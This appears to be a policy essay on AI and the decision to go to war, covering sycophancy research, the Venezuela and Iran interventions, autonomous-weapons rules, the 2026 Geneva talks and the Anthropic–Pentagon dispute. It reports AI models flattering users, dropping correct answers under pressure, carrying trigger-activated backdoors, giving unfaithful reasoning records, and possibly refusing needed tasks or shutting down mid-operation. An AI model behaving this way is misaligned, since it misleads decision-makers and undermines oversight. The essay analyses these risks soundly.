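A language model could also slant an assessment by agreeing with the person who asks for it, which researchers call sycophancy. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested five AI assistants. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, one model's accuracy fell by as much as 27 percentage points. When a user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and the researchers found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their views.

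Those models are obsolete, but newer ones have shown the same fault. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become too flattering. Later that year Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 models endorsed users' behaviour about 50 per cent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. They also found that participants trusted the flattering models more.

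These experiments used quiz questions and personal advice, so their percentages don't apply to intelligence work. An analyst usually gives a model documents and a task instead of announcing an opinion. But a request to "find the signs that Vell is preparing an attack" contains an opinion, and flattery is harder to notice in intelligence work because the questions rarely have answers that anyone can look up. The same mechanism probably operates there, but its strength is uncertain. An agency could measure it by giving a model the same file several times, telling it in half the runs that the minister suspects an attack and in the other half that she doubts one. Because the file is the same, any difference between the two sets of assessments would come from the minister's opinion.

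Human analysts also face pressure to agree. In April 2025 America's National Intelligence Council concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the operations of Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang, in the United States. This contradicted President Trump's grounds for deporting alleged members. An aide to the director of national intelligence had asked for the analysis to be rethought, and the director dismissed the council's head in May. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. The analysts had kept to their conclusion, and the dispute left a record in emails and a published memorandum. A model asked to reconsider might have complied at once, leaving no sign of disagreement.

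### The stated grounds in Venezuela and Iran

On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed targets in and around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face drug trafficking charges. The administration called this a law enforcement operation with military support. Critics replied that an American indictment gives the United States no right to use force abroad, and that drug smuggling is not an armed attack. Trump weakened the official explanation the same day by saying that the United States would "run" Venezuela for a time and that American oil companies would go into the country.

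The factual claims also changed. The administration had described Maduro as the head of a drug cartel, the Cartel de los Soles. In the revised indictment, published after his capture, that name referred to a system of corruption and patronage, not an organisation. Outsiders could see the change by comparing two public documents.

The American and Israeli attack on Iran began on 28 February. Trump said its aim was to eliminate "imminent threats", and cited Iran's nuclear programme and missiles. He had claimed in June 2025 that American bombing had "obliterated" Iran's main nuclear sites. He also said that Iran was working on missiles that would soon reach the United States, although the Pentagon's intelligence agency had estimated in 2025 that Iran might have such missiles by 2035 if it chose to build them. In Schuessler's terms this was overselling, and it required only a more alarming description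 of a real programme, not forged evidence.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave another reason, saying that the United States struck first because it expected Israel to attack Iran and Iran to respond against American forces. Leading Democrats with access to the intelligence said they had seen no evidence of an imminent Iranian attack on the United States. Even if Rubio's forecast was accurate, it does not fit the strict test of imminence well, because the expected Iranian attack depended on an Israeli one that Washington might have tried to prevent.

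Some commentators have argued that AI had already helped to make the case against Iran the year before. They say Palantir's software shaped the findings of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitor nuclear programmes. The agency's governing board declared Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked the next day. The agency had modernised its information systems in a project called MOSAIC, and press reports in 2018 linked Palantir's software to its work on Iran. But the agency's published case rested on uranium traces that laboratories found in samples inspectors had collected at undeclared sites, and on Iran's failure to explain them. Software may have helped inspectors decide where to look, but that is different from producing the finding. Days after Israel attacked, the agency's head also said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic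 Iranian effort to build a bomb.

None of this shows that AI made the case for either intervention. Both governments gave familiar reasons, which critics could challenge with public documents and earlier official statements. Analysts may have used AI to produce some of the secret intelligence behind those reasons, but outsiders cannot tell how much it mattered.

### Five safeguards and how they fail

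Detection software looks for traces of manipulation, such as lip movements that don't match the sound. In the case of the Pakistani general, a commercial tool rated the audio as 99 per cent likely to be AI-generated and the pictures as 3 per cent likely. That was useful, but footage of the original press conference was better evidence because anyone could compare the two videos. Byman and colleagues expect forgers to train their programs against each new detector until the fakes pass. False alarms are a problem too. Suppose 50 of 1,000 clips from a war are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes but flags 5 per cent of the real clips. It will flag 45 fakes and about 48 real clips. A government accused on the basis of genuine footage therefore has a fair chance of finding a detector result to support its denial.

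Signed provenance records, by contrast, help honest people prove that their material is authentic. Under a standard called C2PA, a camera attaches a cryptographic signature to each picture, and editing programs add a record of later changes. If someone alters the file outside this system, the signature no longer matches. But a missing signature proves little, because many websites strip the records when users upload a picture, and most genuine war footage never had them. In 2025 a photographer also found a way to make a Nikon camera sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon revoked its certificates. Even a valid signature doesn't show whether a scene was staged. If Russian agents had filmed actors among false explosions with a suitable camera, the record would have correctly shown that the video was unaltered.

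Governments can also expose a plot before it happens, as Washington tried to do in 2022. Nasu thinks this arguably worked, because it complicated Russia's search for a pretext. It is hard to know, since the film might have failed to appear for other reasons. The releases clearly prepared foreign audiences to doubt Russian claims. But the public has to trust an intelligence service without seeing the evidence, and the method is unlikely to work against that service's own government. If Ostra's ministers were planning the deception, the warning would have to come from an ally or a leak.

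Independent investigators can visit the site, interview witnesses and examine fragments, none of which a forger can alter by editing a video. But they need permission to enter, and they often arrive too late, as the Lytton Commission did in Manchuria. A refusal is grounds for doubt, because a government that has really been attacked usually gains from an inspection, though it may have honest reasons to hide how its sensors work. Investigators would help most if allies agreed before a crisis to withhold support until a small team had spent even two days at the scene.

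A legislature can demand the raw evidence if it learns of the war in time. The administration did not notify Congress of the Venezuela operation until it was under way, and Rubio said it was not the kind of mission officials could announce beforehand. Access also helps only if members use it. Before the 2002 vote on Iraq, only a handful of senators are thought to have read the full secret assessment, which contained objections missing from the public version.

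Even legislators who examine the evidence themselves may disagree about it. In December 2025 a few members of Congress watched the unpublished footage of the second strike on the speedboat. Neither Jim Himes, a Democrat, nor Tom Cotton, a Republican, doubted that it was real. Himes said the footage was among the most troubling things he had seen in public service. Cotton defended the strike, saying the survivors had been trying to right a boat loaded with drugs.

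## What human control requires, and whether rules can secure it

The members of Congress who disagreed about the speedboat footage were judging officers' decisions. If a machine had picked the target, they would first have had to work out whose decision the strike was. People who call for human control over force want each strike to be an identifiable person's decision, but they disagree about what that person must know and be able to do.

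### Three standards

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. According to Anews, a Turkish outlet, the international coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. For the others, it has asked since 2021 for limits on what they target and on where and how long they operate, and for a person who can step in and switch them off.

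The American standard, set by the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Nobody has to approve each target, because a commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the weapon, the place and the settings. The word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon require more supervision over a city than over open sea, but also makes it hard for an outsider to show that anyone has broken the rule.

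President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. It is unclear whether a new version exists. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a modest update and complains that people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

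Other governments, and the United States in international talks, argue that existing law is enough. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians and attacks that would harm them out of proportion to the military gain, and it requires feasible precautions. Those duties apply to people, whatever weapon they use. On this view, a commander who can't foresee what a weapon will hit already breaks the law by launching it, so a treaty would add little. But each state decides for itself whether its software is predictable enough, usually based on secret tests.

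In practice the three standards come to roughly this:

| Test | Meaningful human control | Appropriate human judgment | Existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the target | The commander understands what will trigger an attack, and the weapon doesn't target people | Realistic tests show that the weapon does what the commander intends | The commander has good reason to expect it to hit military targets |
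| Time and area | Strict limits, away from civilians | Limits that match the commander's intentions | No fixed limit, but too wide a search may be indiscriminate |
| Power to stop | A person can intervene in time | Depends on the weapon and the mission | Attackers must call off an attack if they learn the target is civilian, but need not keep a radio link |
| Someone who answers | A person is responsible for each attack | The commander who authorises the weapon's use | The state always, and individuals if they were criminally at fault |

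### One drone over the river

A loitering drone circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Imagine that at 2:40 on the night of the explosions, an artillery commander in Ostra launches one to find Vell's mortar. He gives it 90 minutes to search 40 square kilometres of Vell's bank. It will attack the first object that its software classifies as a mortar.

The commander knows that the drone will look for a mortar, but not which object it will attack or whether there is a mortar there at all. A drilling rig at the quarry might look similar from above. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not clearly cover this drone, because the drone targets equipment, though a hit on a mortar would probably kill the crew. The Pentagon would judge the drone by whether its software had worked in trials over similar ground at night.

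Limits on time and area can greatly reduce the risk of a mistake even if the software stays the same. If the drone passes over 300 vehicles and machines in 90 minutes, and the program mistakes one in 1,000 for a mortar, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent, assuming independent errors. If the commander cuts the search to ten minutes and one square kilometre around the suspected firing point, where there are only five such objects, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. A shorter flight also makes it more likely that what the commander knew at launch is still true when the drone dives.

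The power to stop an attack is harder to preserve. An operator watching the drone's video can call it off until the last few seconds, unless Vell jams the radio. If the drone turns back when jammed, a person stays in control, but Vell can defeat every such drone with a jammer. If it carries on, nobody can correct a mistake. Armies in Ukraine have used software to guide drones through the last stretch of an attack so that jamming doesn't stop them. The ICRC's standard would require the drone to turn back, while the American one could let it continue within the limits the commander had set.

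If the drone hits the drilling rig and kills two workers, Ostra is responsible as a state. The engineers never chose the target, and the commander may not be guilty of a crime, because he relied on test results he had no reason to doubt. Critics of autonomous weapons call this an accountability gap. An army can narrow it by naming, before launch, an officer who accepts the drone's known error rate for that mission. This wouldn't make an honest mistake a crime, but investigators would know whom to question.

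The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would probably reject the 90-minute mission. The Pentagon might approve it over empty desert but not over farms. Supporters of all three standards might well accept the same drone if it were limited to the ten-minute search and had a working radio link. They therefore agree more on how to use a weapon carefully than the diplomacy suggests. They disagree most about jamming and whether the limits should be binding.

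### What the Geneva conference agreed

States party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until the early hours of 21 November. A group of government experts had already agreed by consensus on "elements for an instrument", but not on whether the instrument should be legally binding. A 2025 draft had referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined a term from each camp.

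Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, urged governments to turn these elements into a protocol and negotiate it within one year. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules. Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency relaying Reuters, reported that around 100 countries supported such rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single objection was enough to block the proposal.

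Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", its president, Julien Thoni of Switzerland, said in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was "still open", Anews reported. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that in October 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. That number is probably higher than it would have been for a treaty, because an instrument need not be one.

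Supporters of a treaty want rules before armed forces come to depend on these weapons. The UN human rights office has also warned that armed groups and criminals could get weapons that target people unless states prohibit them. Brazil's ambassador complained that the technology was moving faster than the diplomats, and the history of the talks supports him. At the previous review conference, in December 2021, Russia, India and the United States were among the states that doubted the need for a treaty, according to Newstes, a Russian news site relaying Reuters. That meeting also ended with an agreement to keep talking.

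Opponents argue that humanitarian law already covers these weapons, and the United States has argued in earlier rounds that autonomy can make strikes more precise. They also have military reasons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a 30 September order from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to prepare an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. The US Army plans to speed up fielding autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 financial year. If those plans hold, the United States will have built much of this force by the time the experts report.

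Military need doesn't determine a country's position, however. LB.ua, a Ukrainian outlet relaying a Guardian report, said Russia had dragged out the talks and listed Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol. Ukraine depends on drones at least as heavily as Russia does. It may think binding limits would leave it enough freedom, or it may have supported a protocol it expected Russia to block.

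In 2028 the same states could block a binding protocol again. Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Campaigners and friendly governments also went outside the convention to get the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Most countries joined that treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. A treaty without the main military powers would still bind many buyers and makers of drones, but it would do little to prevent a flash war between those powers.

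### Could anyone tell who was cheating?

The most serious objection to a treaty is that nobody could verify compliance. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but a drone that needs a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update might turn one into the other. To prove compliance, a state would have to show rivals its code, and they might learn from it how to fool its drones. A state that kept the rules would also risk losing to one that cheated, so each would have a reason to prepare to cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, which has no inspectors, and ran a vast secret programme anyway.

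Supporters of a treaty can reply that much of the law of war works without inspectors. The convention's own protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and states seem largely to have complied with it. This precedent is weaker than it looks because few armies thought they needed blinding lasers to win.

Investigators could check compliance with some of the rules after an attack. A drone's battery or fuel limits how long it can search, and wreckage can show whether it carried a radio that would have let someone call it off. Both sides in Ukraine have recovered large numbers of enemy drones. A treaty could also require armed forces to keep a signed record of who approved each strike. If 5 per cent of strikes had no approval, investigators who examined 60 records at random would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one of them. But the state would hold the records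 and could forge or withhold them, and even a genuine record would not show how carefully someone had considered a strike before approving it.

The objection therefore seems very strong against a ban on having a capability and weaker against limits on how armies use it. An army can hide code in a laboratory, but a drone that searches for targets over a city for two hours leaves witnesses and debris. Even unverified rules can influence an army's own lawyers and give an ally a reason to refuse to sell it parts. But these effects would not reassure a general who expected the enemy to switch off its limits on the first day of a war.

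### A treaty that one click could avoid

Rules about autonomous weapons depend on whether a person approves each attack, so an army could avoid them by adding an operator who clicks "approve" every few seconds. The targeting software would then count as decision support, which neither Directive 3000.09 nor the proposed protocol covers. Planners at Minab were already working this way, and a person reportedly still had to approve each target.

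Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, describe how software can narrow a decision that formally belongs to a person. In their example, a target is about to move, and an analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already in the area. The system suggests a bomb with a larger blast radius and gives a new estimate of the harm to civilians. Officers and a military lawyer then decide by weighing that harm against the risk that the target escapes, but the software has supplied both the option and the estimate.

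IAPS's memo proposes extending the directive to such systems. The Pentagon would name one accountable person for each engagement that relied on AI-generated targets. Operators would have to review every target carefully at each stage, and the software would keep a readable record of its reasoning. Lawyers would review the software as a "means or method of warfare", as they do new weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want reliability standards for purchases, training for commanders as well as operators, and more money for testing, including tests to detect whether someone has tampered with a model so that it behaves normally until it receives a particular signal.

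Naming an accountable person and keeping records would be fairly easy, and would have helped investigators after Minab. The duty to review carefully is much harder to enforce, since people check less when they are hurried or trust the machine. Without a limit on how many targets a team may approve in a day, the review could become a formality. A record of a model's reasoning helps only if the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer, so Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for "faithful" records.

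### Does any rule reach the decision to go to war?

Suppose now that the drone works as intended. It searches one square kilometre for ten minutes, finds a real mortar, and destroys it while an operator watches and a named officer takes responsibility. It has passed every test. But if the explosions came from the quarry and Vell's mortar had never fired, Ostra has attacked its neighbour. Humanitarian law determines whether the mortar was a lawful target, but only the Charter's rules on self-defence determine whether Ostra could lawfully fire at anything in Vell that night.

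The new Geneva mandate concerns how to apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, "alongside other possible measures". A protocol agreed under this mandate could still prevent some accidental wars. If it required a person to authorise each attack, it would bar Ostra from connecting its microphones to the guns that returned fire at 2:11. But it would not affect the two-sentence assessment that the prime minister read before five o'clock, or the software behind it.

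A few promises come closer. Several nuclear states have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, and Bessent has described an understanding with China that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI that explicitly includes decision-support systems, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. The declaration is not legally binding, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. A requirement to keep a human involved would also be met if a prime minister ordered an attack herself after reading a bad AI forecast.

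A rule aimed at this problem would have to cover what leaders know when they decide. The forecast log suggested earlier, which a parliamentary committee could read, would be a start if it also recorded what other software had contributed to the case for war. Governments could adopt the log without waiting for a treaty or needing other states to verify it. It would work badly where the same party controlled the government and the committee, or where the decision had to be made overnight. No Geneva proposal described here includes such a log.

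### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the diplomats argued, the American company Anthropic tried to set limits by contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024 under terms that forbade "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

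Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February 2026, but said no supplier would hold a veto over his department. Officials also feared the software might fail during an operation. A Pentagon memorandum cited an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives both accounts.

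Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In April the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

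The two courts reached different results. On 27 August a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the first law. She noted that Hegseth had also threatened to declare the company essential to national security, which was hard to reconcile with treating it as a saboteur. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority read the second law as covering anyone who might alter a product so that it stopped working, whatever their motive. It found that the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing the contract term, not for its speech. In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson thought Congress had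 meant the law to cover deception and sabotage, not a company openly enforcing its own terms.

In a passage reproduced in RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), the court's majority took seriously the dangers of both a model that shuts down during an operation and one that hallucinates targets. It left the president and the defence secretary to weigh those dangers, and did not decide who was right about autonomous weapons.

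Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. A Pentagon official said in September that the department had already moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers.

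### Can a supplier's terms do the work of law?

A supplier's one real advantage over diplomats is that it knows how its model fails and can change its terms in a week. But Anthropic's limits were only promises by the Pentagon. The California judge found that the company could not technically enforce them or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The appeals court pointed out that Anthropic also has influence through training, which shapes how each new version behaves. A model trained to refuse certain tasks might enforce a limit that a contract can't. It might also refuse a task that soldiers' lives depended on, which is what the Pentagon fears.

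The government can also change suppliers. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and risking a designation. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that this will discourage companies from adopting safeguards at all. Trump's June memorandum goes further by requiring agencies to ensure that nobody can "disable, degrade, or modify" a military AI system without approval (White House wording, quoted in Gokmen's 2026 *Trump signs ‘historic directive’ on AI in National Security Enterprise*). European companies would be no better protected, since Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

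The Pentagon's objection to a company's veto is also a good democratic argument. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and a company that forbids a use of force today could permit it tomorrow for a larger contract. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Anthropic in court, agrees that private negotiations are the wrong place to settle such limits. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he blames Congress for leaving the public dependent on companies' whims. He is writing about surveillance, but the same reasoning applies to weapons.

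Anthropic's terms would not have covered a decision to go to war. They allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, so an agency could have followed them fully and still asked Claude whether a neighbouring country was about to attack.
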